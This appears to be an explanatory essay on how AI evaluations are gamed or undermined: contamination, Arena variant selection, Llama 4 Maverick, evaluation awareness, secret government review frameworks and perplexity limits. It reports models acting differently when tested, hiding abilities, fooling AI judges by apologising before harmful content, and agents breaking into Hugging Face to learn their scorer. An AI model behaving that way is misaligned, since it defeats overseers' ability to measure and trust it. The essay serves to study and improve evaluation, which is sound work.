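How well a model does on leaked questions depends on how often it saw them in training. To measure this, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained dozens of small models from scratch, with between 34 million and 344 million weights. They mixed from 0 to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions, into the training text.

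Models trained on up to 10 copies of the problems solved almost none of them, as did models trained on no copies. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. Larger models benefited more from the same number of copies.

The contaminated models hadn't learned any maths. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, scores fell back to almost zero. Scores also depended on temperature, a setting that controls how often a language model picks a word other than the most likely one. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut the score of models that had seen 1,000 copies by a factor of about 40. One wrong word can ruin a memorised solution, and a long solution has more places where one can occur.

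Even a single copy of the test left traces, although it didn't raise the score. Almost all the models that had seen one copy predicted the text of the solutions better than Schaeffer and colleagues estimate a model could after unlimited training on clean text. They extrapolated that estimate a long way from five small model sizes. Still, the result suggests that an auditor who can see output probabilities might detect contamination well before it affects the score.

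The figure of 100 copies can't be assumed to hold for commercial models. A hundred copies of MATH come to about 140 million tokens, which is 2% of the training text of the largest model in the experiment but would be about 0.002% of Olmo 3's main training run. Schaeffer and colleagues found that additional fresh text dilutes the effect of contamination, but that larger models memorise more. The experiment can't show which effect would be stronger at a thousand times the size. It also can't show how memory and skill combine, because the clean models had no skill at maths.

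### Detecting contamination

The most direct way to check whether a model has seen a test is to search its training data, as the Olmo team did. Outsiders usually have to infer it from the model's behaviour. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests checking whether the model can recite test questions word for word, and whether it does as well on paraphrased versions. It also recommends writing questions from material that is newer than the model's training data or was never on the web.

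None of these methods is conclusive. A model may have learned an answer without being able to recite the question, and a large model may recognise a paraphrase that a small one would miss. Changing the numbers in a maths problem is a stricter check because the memorised answer is then wrong. New questions work too, but a tester has to check that they are no harder than the old ones before blaming contamination for a lower score.

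Keeping the test items from the developer prevents memorisation, and disclosing the training data, even if only to an auditor, exposes copied items. Keeping the criterion secret makes little difference to memorisation, since knowing that a test consists of competition problems doesn't reveal the answers. But a developer can produce similar examples from a description of the test or a few samples. Keeping the items secret doesn't prevent this, and to detect it, an auditor with the training data would have to search for similar tasks as well as copied ones.

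### The best of 27

Chatbot Arena, also called LMArena, is a website that ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types in a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns these votes into a score for each model using a statistical method that, like chess ratings, accounts for the strength of a model's opponents. Visitors write new prompts every day, so a developer can't simply memorise the test.

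Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed about 2 million of these contests between 243 models. They found that the site let some companies privately enter many variants of a model and publish only their preferred variant's score. Meta had 27 private variants on the site in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 in the first three months of the year. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic labs, which suggests that many developers didn't know about the option.

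Many of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company that competes on the same leaderboard, and they acknowledge this. But the statistical problem they describe doesn't depend on their affiliation.

Suppose a company enters 27 equally good variants. Luck makes each score too high or too low, and the standard error measures the typical size of this error. If the errors follow a bell curve, each score has a 97.5% chance of being less than 1.96 standard errors too high. The chance that all 27 scores are below that threshold is 0.975^27, or about 50%. So about half the time, the best score is at least 1.96 standard errors too high. On average, the best score is 2.0 standard errors too high.

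Singh and colleagues tried this on the site itself by entering the same model twice without telling the organisers. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11 points if they are the usual 95% intervals. The table uses that standard error to express the effect of luck in points.

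| Equally good variants entered | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | In Arena points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |

Singh and colleagues want the site to limit each company to a fixed number of private variants at a time, perhaps three. With only that limit, a company could still gain about 9 points by luck, because the first few extra entries help most. Their other main proposal is that the site should publish every score permanently. This would be more effective because readers could see how many attempts a high score took.

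A company's variants usually differ, so the company gains more than the table shows. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models in between. They also simulated the gain from choosing among variants of different quality, but their paper's figures are hard to reconcile. It gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 from 20 in another.

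Part of this gain is legitimate. If people really do prefer one variant's answers, releasing it is good for users. The part due to luck is misleading, and the site could remove it by discarding the votes from private testing and scoring the chosen variant on new votes.

Developers who test private variants on the site get data as well as scores. Companies that serve their models to the site through their own systems see every prompt visitors send to those models, and future prompts tend to be similar. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 30%. They also fine-tuned a model on mixtures containing different amounts of Arena data. With 70% Arena data, the model won 49.9% of its contests on ArenaHard, a separate test built from similar prompts, compared with 23.5% with none. It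 improved little on other tasks.

Secrecy would not have prevented companies from selecting among variants on the Arena, because the prompts don't exist until visitors write them, and a company can learn what visitors like by entering variants. Disclosing training data would show whether a company had trained on Arena prompts, but not how many variants it had entered. To find that out, people need the record of tests, including those with results unfavorable to the company.

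### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 a Meta model called "Llama-4 Maverick Experimental" reached second place on the Arena, but the Llama 4 Maverick that Meta released to the public was a different model. Ferrara (2026) recounts in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* that the site's organisers acknowledged the discrepancy within days and said Meta had not interpreted their policy as they expected. The organisers published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and changed the rules.

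Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying in an interview that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests. LeCun had left Meta by then, and his remark doesn't show who knew what, but it makes an innocent misunderstanding less likely.

Testing one model and releasing another differs from choosing the best of 27 variants. A company that releases its highest-scoring variant gives users the model that earned the score, even if the score overstates the model's ability. In the Maverick case, the public saw one model's rank but downloaded a different model. Keeping the scoring criterion or test items secret would not have prevented this, and disclosing the released model's training data would not have exposed it. Outsiders discovered the mismatch because they could compare the released model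 with the one on the Arena. An auditor who sees only a developer's reported scores needs a way to confirm which weights produced them.

### Models that recognise tests

Unlike the earlier examples, which all require somebody to train on a test or choose what to enter, evaluation awareness may not require anybody to do anything. It is now common enough that Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that it has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether models act as their developers intend.

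A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as usual, so Anthropic checks in its audits for awareness that affects what the model does. An investigator uses tools that read the model's internal state, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that test awareness seems connected to a concrete choice. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 reached this level, up from 36% for another recent model, Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic reveals almost nothing about whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers don't know which way to correct the results.

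Open weights let researchers compare more models. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, studied 37 open-weight models with between 0.5 billion and 32 billion weights. The models read transcripts of conversations and judged whether each came from a test or real use. Twenty-four did better than chance. The best had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.82 for people in earlier research, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

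Much of this ability to recognise tests came from recognising their format. Test questions tend to have numbered options and tidy wording. Nayan and colleagues therefore tried prompts that included real requests written like exam questions and tests written like casual messages, so that the format no longer revealed the purpose. The best score fell to 0.62, and several of the stronger models dropped to about chance. One of Google's Gemma models recognised over 90% of the tests that looked like tests, but it also mistook nearly all the real requests in that format for tests.

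Nayan and colleagues also checked whether a model's beliefs about its situation affect how safely it behaves. They gave 35 models harmful requests, sometimes adding a sentence about the situation. On average, the models complied with 18% of the plain requests, 13% when told that a grader would assess the answer, and 12% when told that the situation was real. The models seem to have become more careful at any reminder that their answer mattered, whereas a model that behaved well only for examiners would have become less careful when told that the situation was real. A few models complied much more when told that the situation was hypothetical, one of them by 30 percentage points.

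Nayan and colleagues conclude that test results make models look safer than they are in use. OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the opposite for AI agents in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. All six models they compared did worse in safety tests than in similar situations from real use, where an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do.

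The gap may exist because the models misunderstood the tests. It was largest for models that most often stated a wrong idea of what a test was for. Telling the agents that they were in a test made no significant difference. They did much better when the researchers told them the test's real objective, and much worse when given a false one. For example, an agent that thinks a test measures persistence might ignore a warning that it would heed in real use.

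Knowing the criterion matters more here than knowing that a test is under way, and keeping the criterion secret has mixed effects. Secrecy makes it harder for a model to tailor its behavior to the criterion, but a model that guesses wrong can look less safe than it is. The better solution is a test so similar to ordinary work that the model has nothing to guess. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method that comes close, in which OpenAI takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, and has the new model continue them from a fixed starting point. But this method can only cover situations that users have already brought up, and few outside auditors have conversations to replay.

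### Do published tests teach models to recognise them?

A model could learn about alignment tests from the many papers that describe them, often with sample prompts and earlier models' answers. If this were the main cause of evaluation awareness, testers could reduce it by publishing less.

Some evidence points to other causes. In the comparison by Nayan and colleagues, fine-tuning a model to follow instructions raised its AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17, while making a model ten times larger raised it by only about 0.07. A fine-tuned model and its base model were pretrained on the same text, so pretraining text about tests can't explain the difference by itself. But base models are poor at answering questions of any kind, and a developer's fine-tuning examples may include tests.

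The results on format also suggest that secrecy would have limited benefits. A model that has seen thousands of published exams can recognise a new one by its layout, even if it has never read about that exam. And models can look for the scoring criterion themselves, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face to learn how their scorer worked.

None of these studies trained otherwise identical models on different numbers of test descriptions and compared them, as Schaeffer and colleagues did with test items. The experiment would be expensive. Models with 2 billion weights or fewer were close to chance at recognising tests, so it would require models several times larger than the ones Schaeffer and colleagues used.

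Models would probably develop some evaluation awareness even if testers published nothing. Published descriptions of tests may well add to it, particularly by helping a model guess what a test is for, but the evidence for this is weak.

Secret test items therefore help only if they also look like real use. Disclosing training data would let an auditor see whether a model had read about a test, but not whether this affected its behaviour. Access to the weights is more useful because it lets the auditor probe the model's activations. Nayan and colleagues reworded prompts so that models did worse than chance at judging which were tests, but probes of the activations still separated tests from real use with an AUROC above 0.98. They studied activations mainly in small Gemma models, so the result may not hold for the largest models.

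### Defeat devices

Ferrara argues that many of these cases have the same structure as the Volkswagen emissions scandal. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting its diesel cars with software that detected when a car was on laboratory test rollers. The software then changed the engine settings so the car produced far less pollution than it did on the road. Such software is a "defeat device" under American and European law.

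By Ferrara's definition, an AI system contains a defeat device if it has three things:

- a discriminator, which is some property of the input that separates tests from real use;
- a concealed swap, meaning that the system behaves differently depending on that property, and neither the system nor its operator has declared this;
- a gap, meaning that the system does better in tests than in real use by the test's stated criterion.

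| Case | Discriminator | Concealed swap | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen's diesel cars | Signs that the car is on rollers | Cleaner engine settings | Less pollution in the laboratory than on the road |
| Contamination | The model has memorised the question | It recalls an answer instead of working one out | 70.5% instead of 60% in the example above |
| Llama 4 Maverick | The prompt comes from the Arena | A different model answers | A high rank that the released model had not earned |
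| Best of 27 equal variants | None | None | About two standard errors, all luck |
| Evaluation awareness | Format, or other signs of a test | In some models | Varies; Hsu and Arnesen's agents did worse in tests |

Maverick is the closest match to Volkswagen, although the word "Experimental" in its name was a hint that the tested model differed from the released one. Choosing the best of many equal variants falls outside the definition because the model doesn't change between the test and real use. Evaluation awareness meets the definition only when it makes a model look better. Ferrara distinguishes the stated criterion from the intended one for models that deliberately underperform. A model that hides a dangerous ability passes the test but defeats its purpose.

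One objection is that this puts deliberate cheating in the same category as unintended learning. Someone at Volkswagen wrote the software, but perhaps no one meant to deceive if a model learned to recognise tests as a by-product of training, or if a developer's web crawler picked up a test by accident. Ferrara treats intention as a separate question, and classes a device as "engineered" if an operator put it there and "emergent" if it came from training. Contamination fits neither label well, and Ferrara calls it engineered but incidental. The concealment condition has a similar problem, because a developer can't declare something it doesn't know about.

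Ferrara replies that people can test a definition based on behaviour by varying the input and watching what changes, and that customers are affected the same way whether or not a misleading score was deliberate. Both points are reasonable, but they support a neutral term just as well, and Ferrara chose "defeat device" partly because it denotes a violation in law. The definition is a good way to find cases that need investigating. Before punishing anyone, a regulator would still have to find out what the developer knew, which requires internal records as well as test results.

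The emissions test for Volkswagen's cars was public. Without needing the cars' software, a team at West Virginia University measured their emissions on ordinary roads and found that they were much higher than in the laboratory. The equivalent for AI is to compare a model's test results with its behaviour in real use. Hsu and Arnesen were able to do this because they work at OpenAI, which has the records of how people use its models.

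## Should the criteria used to judge AI models be public?

Emissions limits are public because carmakers can't design engines to meet a secret limit. Volkswagen's software cheated by exploiting a different part of the emissions test, the laboratory routine. Hiding the limit would have hurt honest carmakers without preventing the cheating. Tests of AI models also have several parts, and a good reason to hide one part may not justify hiding the others.

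### The parts of an evaluation

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a model could break into company networks for someone with no technical skill. It builds simulated networks, lets the model attack them, and requires extra safeguards for any model that breaks into at least 10% of them. The table separates what the test measures (the criterion) from the score that triggers the safeguards (the threshold), because a regulator could publish one without the other.

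| Part | In this example | What publication gives the public | What it gives a developer who wants to pass without being safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep hacking tools from unskilled criminals | A chance to say that the regulator is worried about the wrong thing | Almost nothing |
| Criterion | Share of simulated company networks the model breaks into | A view of what the test leaves out, such as attacks on people's phones | The same view, and so a list of dangers it can ignore |
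| Threshold | Under 10% | A way to argue that the limit is too lax, and to notice if it moves | A target to finish just below |
| Scoring method | A break-in counts if the model copies a marked file within eight hours | The meaning of the score, and the means to repeat the test | Ways to lower the score alone, such as training the model to leave marked files alone |
| Test items | The networks themselves | A check that the tasks are realistic | The chance to train the model to fail on exactly these networks |
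| Results | 7% | A comparison between models, and a check on the regulator's decision | Little, unless they show how the model did on each item |

There is little reason to hide a test's purpose, but good reason to hide its items while the test is in use. Whether to hide the criterion is less clear, but a developer that submits a model for a hacking test can guess most of it anyway, and outside experts can't point out what it omits if they never see it.

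If a regulator publishes a maximum score of, say, 10%, a company whose model scores 11% has a reason to look for an easy way to lose two points, much as loan applicants bunch at a known cut-off. If the regulator publishes results too, outsiders can at least see suspicious bunching, such as five models in a row at 9.8%. But if the threshold is secret, an official could move it to suit a favoured company and nobody would know.

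Criteria also contain value judgements. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. One had worked on a mental-health benchmark and said that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to identify harm in their own field. Others saw disagreement among raters as a sign that people really differ about what is safe. Five interviews can't show how common these views are, but if experts disagree about what counts as harm, a regulator that decides in private is making a political choice for everybody. That seems a better reason to publish criteria than any technical one.

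### One set of answers, five scores

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) shows how much the scoring method matters. The paper examines five published benchmarks that test whether a model helps with harmful requests. All five draw their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies, but each has its own prompts and its own scorer, which is another AI model with instructions for judging the answers.

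Thirteen open-weight models answered every prompt once. Each of the five scorers then judged all the answers, including answers to the other benchmarks' prompts. For the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, the scorers judged these shares of the answers unsafe:

| Scorer | Share judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | about 45% |
| HarmEval | about 35% |
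| HEx-PHI | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | about 12% |

The scorers judged the same answers, but ForbiddenQuestions' own scorer counts nearly anything that resembles an answer as unsafe, while JailbreakBench's counts only answers with specific harmful details. If a regulator allowed 20% unsafe answers, these models would on average pass with one scorer and fail with the other four.

Across all the benchmarks, changing the scorer typically moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did (a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points against 9.9). This held for 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive because their sample was small. Google's Gemma 2 always ranked among the three safest models, but the rank of a model fine-tuned for finance varied by nine places depending on the prompts and scorer. The benchmarks ranked models in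 a similar order for fraud and adult content, but their rankings differed much more for privacy, political campaigning and hate.

The scorers ran on models that are now old, and newer scorers might make fewer mistakes. They would still disagree with each other, because the benchmarks' instructions define harm differently and a better scorer would follow its instructions more closely.

A regulator that publishes a criterion and a threshold but not its scoring method tells the public very little. But publishing the method lets a developer train a model to score well with a known judge. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite earlier work in which opening with an apology shifted some judges' preferences by up to 98%, so a model could learn to apologise and then give a recipe it should have withheld.

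A tester that uses an AI model as a judge can publish the scoring instructions, the scale, and how often the judge agrees with human raters, without naming the model. It can also replace the model occasionally, as long as it rescores older answers so that results stay comparable. People should also read a sample of the answers, since they would notice an answer that apologizes as if refusing and then gives the harmful recipe anyway.

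### The White House framework

Much less of the American government's system for reviewing new models is public. It began with a White House executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities, along with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

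The other was to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can use it to ask whether its model is covered, give the government up to 30 days' access before anyone else outside the company, and help choose "trusted partners" who get the model early. The order states that it doesn't authorise a mandatory licence. But according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the Commerce Department issued a directive ten days later that led Anthropic to suspend worldwide access to two models within ninety minutes. Companies deciding whether to volunteer would presumably take that into account.

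On August 3 a White House official said the framework was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework. The official said, however, that the administration wouldn't broadcast something to everyone just because it was unclassified.

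The next day officials went through the text with invited companies, including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Nobody could scan or photograph the document, so even the companies that have seen it are working largely from memory.

The public knows about the framework only through leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4 reports that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly. During the review, the developer's own employees would have limited access to the model, and detailed logs would record who used it. The final text has no process for companies to report incidents publicly, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of September 9. A source quoted in that article described the definition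 of a covered model as the government telling companies that they know when they are making one.

A definition that vague gives a developer no precise target, but a developer can avoid the review without one by deciding that its model isn't state of the art. The vagueness also lets an official who dislikes a company decide that its model qualifies.

Twenty-eight organisations asked the president on September 9 to publish the White House AI framework, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They range from Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accept that the government may have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions, but want to see the framework's standards, requirements and structure. They also argue that sharing the rules with only the largest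 companies could entrench those companies.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, requested the documents on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records, with nine exemptions. It sued four agencies on September 1. The first release was 132 pages, almost all of it redacted, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce the key documents.

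The refusal came on October 30 and covered all 30 records that the government had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's index:

| Records | Pages | Exemptions cited |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | 1 (national security); 3 (information protected by another law, here the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015); 5 (presidential communications, internal deliberations and legal advice) |
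| A May draft of an executive order on AI security, which discusses legal authority | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | 1 and 3; 4 (confidential commercial information) |

Exemption 1 covers only properly classified information, which seems to conflict with the official's remark in August. Under stricter conditions, officials can classify a document after someone has requested it, and they may have done so here. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these grounds.

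Fear of gaming isn't among the stated grounds, and the White House didn't respond when Semafor asked for its reasons, according to *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. Fear of gaming would be a weak reason anyway, because developers are the ones who could game the review, and the leading ones have read the framework. The order even lets officials share the classified assessments with developers "as appropriate". Protect Democracy wants the government to publish the procedure, the participants and the criteria for choosing partners, which would be of little use to anyone trying to get a dangerous model through the review. It has not asked for the tests or the threshold.

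There may be better reasons for keeping the trusted partners' names secret. The government says the names come from confidential customer lists, and a list of who holds an unreleased hacking model would help a thief who wanted to steal it. But these reasons don't apply to the rules for selecting partners or to the number of partners.

Secrecy also weakens the review. Protect Democracy argues that Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, and that excluded companies can't find out why they were excluded. Independent evaluators can't tell whether the government tests for the behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach, so they may duplicate its work or leave a gap. Semafor reports that companies that officials didn't brief may decline to take part because they know too little about what they would be agreeing to.

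### Bank stress tests

The US Federal Reserve has spent much longer on the question of what to publish. Every year it imagines a severe recession and estimates how much each large bank would lose. The result determines how much capital, roughly the shareholders' money available to absorb losses, the bank must hold above the minimum. The extra amount, called the stress capital buffer, is

starting capital ratio − lowest ratio in the imagined recession + one year's planned dividends,

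with a floor of 2.5%, where every term is a share of the bank's risk-weighted assets. If a bank starts at 12%, falls to 9% and plans dividends worth 0.5%, its buffer is 3.5%. Banks usually regard capital as expensive, so they have a strong incentive to make the projected fall smaller.

Most parts of this evaluation have long been public: its purpose, the capital ratio used as the criterion, the minimum ratio, the details of the recession and each bank's results. The Fed withheld much of the scoring method (the models that estimate losses on particular loans in a recession). It published descriptions of the models and, from 2019, estimated loss rates for some groups of loans.

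The Fed explained in 2017 that if banks had the full models, they could change their holdings in ways that improved their results without reducing their risks. They might also all make the same changes, and so suffer in the same crisis. The Fed also worried that banks would copy its models instead of developing their own, and would then miss whatever the Fed had missed.

To illustrate the first two problems, suppose the Fed's model predicts losses of 4% on each of two kinds of loan. In a real recession, the safer kind would lose 3% and the riskier kind, which pays more interest, would lose 8%. A bank with $50 billion of each has a predicted loss of $4 billion and a real one of $5.5 billion. If it can read the model, it will move the whole $100 billion into the riskier loans, and every other bank can find the same flaw. The bank's predicted loss is still $4 billion, but its real loss is now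 $8 billion.

The banks had a serious complaint, however, because the secret models determined how much capital they were legally required to hold, and nobody outside the Fed could comment on them. Banking and business groups sued over this in December 2024. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish the models in full and to invite comments on them, on any significant changes, and on each year's imagined recession. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, opposed the plan, warning that it would weaken the test. In February 2026 the Fed's board adopted that year's recession scenario after public comment. It also kept banks' existing capital buffers in place until 2027 so that it could consider comments on the models before using them to set new buffers.

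The American regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two giant mortgage companies, had earlier tied their capital to a stress test whose model was public, but the government still had to take over both companies in 2008. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, found that the regulator never updated the part of the model they studied while the rule was in force, and that the fall in house prices used in the test was too mild. Neither fault proves that the companies gamed the test, and a secret model that nobody updated would have missed the losses too. But a duty to consult on every change can slow a regulator's updates, and a public model that rarely changes gives banks years to find its flaws.

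Secrecy can also discourage good behaviour. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams (2023) analyse a regulator deciding whether to reveal the model it uses to test banks. Banks can game the test if they know the model, but if they don't, they may avoid socially valuable investments for fear of failing. The regulator can counteract that fear by making the test easier, but in some cases it does better to disclose part of the model. Similarly, an AI developer that doesn't know what a government review penalises might, out of caution, leave out a feature that helps people repair insecure software.

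The Fed keeps banks from exploiting its published recession scenario by applying it to holdings they can no longer change. It has traditionally announced the scenario in February and applied it to what each bank held on the previous December 31. The 2025 proposal would move that date back to September 30, because banks would see a draft scenario in the autumn. An AI tester could likewise collect a fixed copy of a developer's weights before revealing any test questions. The developer could then read every question but couldn't train that copy on them, although the next model would need new questions.

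### Limits measured by perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. As The Next Web (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the yardstick. This measures how well a model predicts text:

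perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ),

where N is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability is always one in four, the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower number means better prediction.

Perplexity is appealing because anyone with access to a model's output probabilities can calculate it on any text, including text written yesterday, without an AI judge whose scores might be disputed. But Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also thought it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures on the measure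 and offered to collaborate.

Independent evidence supports the first objection. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, found that people did worse at this task than even a small version of GPT-3, which was far less capable than a person at nearly everything else. If a limit were defined by human performance at prediction, models would therefore have exceeded it years ago.

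A limit is easy to game partly because it reverses the usual incentive: a developer close to it wants its model to look worse. Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 0.5 throughout a text, for a perplexity of 2. The developer could flatten all the probabilities so that the right token gets 0.25, which doubles the perplexity to 4. The order of the tokens stays the same, so a model that always picks the most likely token gives the same answers as before. An auditor could detect this by sharpening the probabilities again and checking whether the perplexity falls.

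A developer that gets around the limit without doing anything dishonest is harder to deal with. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at finding security flaws without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Kaplan expects that a company that wanted to stay under the limit would do more reinforcement learning, and the most dangerous abilities might grow while the official number stayed the same.

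Secrecy can't fix either problem. Companies can't agree to respect a limit they can't see, and anyone who knows that the measure is perplexity can flatten the model's probabilities without knowing which texts the tester will use. Keeping the texts private would only stop a developer from training the model to do badly on them. A better agreement would also test what models can do, such as completing long tasks or breaking into simulated networks, so that a company couldn't stay under the limit by improving only the abilities that perplexity doesn't measure.

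### Private, rotating and delayed test items

When the criterion is sound, a tester can publish it and keep the test questions private, but outsiders then can't check whether the questions are good. The tester can release a few sample questions and let independent experts review the rest in confidence. Private questions also tend to leak through use. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can record every question the tester sends, unless the two sides use some form of double-blind evaluation.

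A driving theory test can draw its questions at random from a large public pool because few learners will memorise a thousand answers. But an AI developer can train a model on the whole pool in an afternoon, so random selection is useful only if the pool is private or the tester can generate new items, for instance by changing the layout and passwords of a simulated network for each test.

Rotation means replacing the items regularly. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that does this with questions based on recent material, such as new maths competitions and research papers. But new items add luck to the comparison between rounds. If a model can really do 80% of the tasks in a field, its score on 200 randomly chosen tasks has a standard error of

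√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 2.8 percentage points,

and the difference between two such rounds has a standard error of 4 points. A tester shouldn't read much into a gain of 3 points. It can reduce the problem by carrying some private items over from one round to the next, as exam boards do, to check whether the new ones are harder.

Repeated attempts also make a lucky high score more likely, as they can on Chatbot Arena. Suppose the pass mark is 85% and a model's true average is 80%. The model has roughly a 4% chance of passing on any one set of 200 tasks, but about a 20% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. A tester that rotates its items should therefore limit retakes and publish the results of every attempt.

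With delayed publication, the tester releases test items once it has stopped using them. Outsiders can then find faulty questions and recalculate old scores, which is useful because it may embarrass the tester. The delay needs to be short because, if companies release new models every few months, an error discovered after two years will have affected decisions about several generations of models. Developers and models can still learn from retired items what the next round will look like, so the tester has to vary both format and content. Items that are dangerous in themselves should never become public.

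Independent scoring prevents a company from choosing which results to report, provided the outside scorer holds the weights and reports every run. But independence alone doesn't make a score meaningful. Two equally honest scorers could report 12% and 97% for the same answers, as those in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's experiment did, and a company allowed to pick its scorer could hire the one whose results were more favorable. The regulator should therefore choose the scoring rules, publish them, and apply them to every company.

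These arrangements help only if they cover the tests that companies use to decide whether to release a model. The industry developers Li and colleagues interviewed said they didn't use published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations. They relied on internal attempts to make models misbehave, records of how people used the models, and complaints. One interviewee thought a benchmark score did little more than let a company say its product was fine. If a law required disclosure only for published benchmarks, companies could comply without revealing how they decide that a model is safe enough to release.

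## What can outsiders do once a model's weights are public?

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it no longer decides who tests the model or how. Anyone with enough computing power can run it, so outsiders don't have to rely on the benchmarks the company chose or wait for an invitation like the one METR received. They can also retrain the model to help with requests the company trained it to refuse, and the company will probably never find out.

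### What auditors gain

People who download the weights get full white-box access. They can also keep their test questions private from the developer by running the model on their own machines.

Outsiders can test an open-weight model on their own computers without sending the questions to its developer, which is especially useful for dangerous subjects. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a biology test that OpenAI built from laboratory procedures that scientists had used themselves and that don't appear online. OpenAI ran the test on open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba without having to send the questions to these competitors' servers.

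A downloaded model also stays the same. Companies can update or withdraw hosted models. For example, METR's investigators couldn't question the main model in the Hugging Face breach because OpenAI had deactivated it. With open weights, a second team can repeat an experiment years later on the identical model.

Public weights have already let outsiders learn things they could hardly have learned otherwise. Outsiders could show that Meta had entered a different version of Llama 4 Maverick in Chatbot Arena because they could compare it with the released one. Nayan and colleagues found signs of evaluation awareness in the activations of Google's Gemma models that did not appear in the models' answers. Wallace and colleagues found that, on most of their biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of the model OpenAI was about to release.

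Many auditors still don't have the hardware to run the largest models. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model from 2026, has 320 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 640 gigabytes, so an academic without a cluster of AI chips has to rent one.

### What the weights don't show

Nobody knows how to work backwards from a model's weights to the full training data, the reward rules or the developer's reasons. Özcan and colleagues point out that users can't rebuild a model from scratch without the training data and code. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the Chinese open-weight developer Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, also acknowledges that open weights alone don't allow anyone to reproduce the training.

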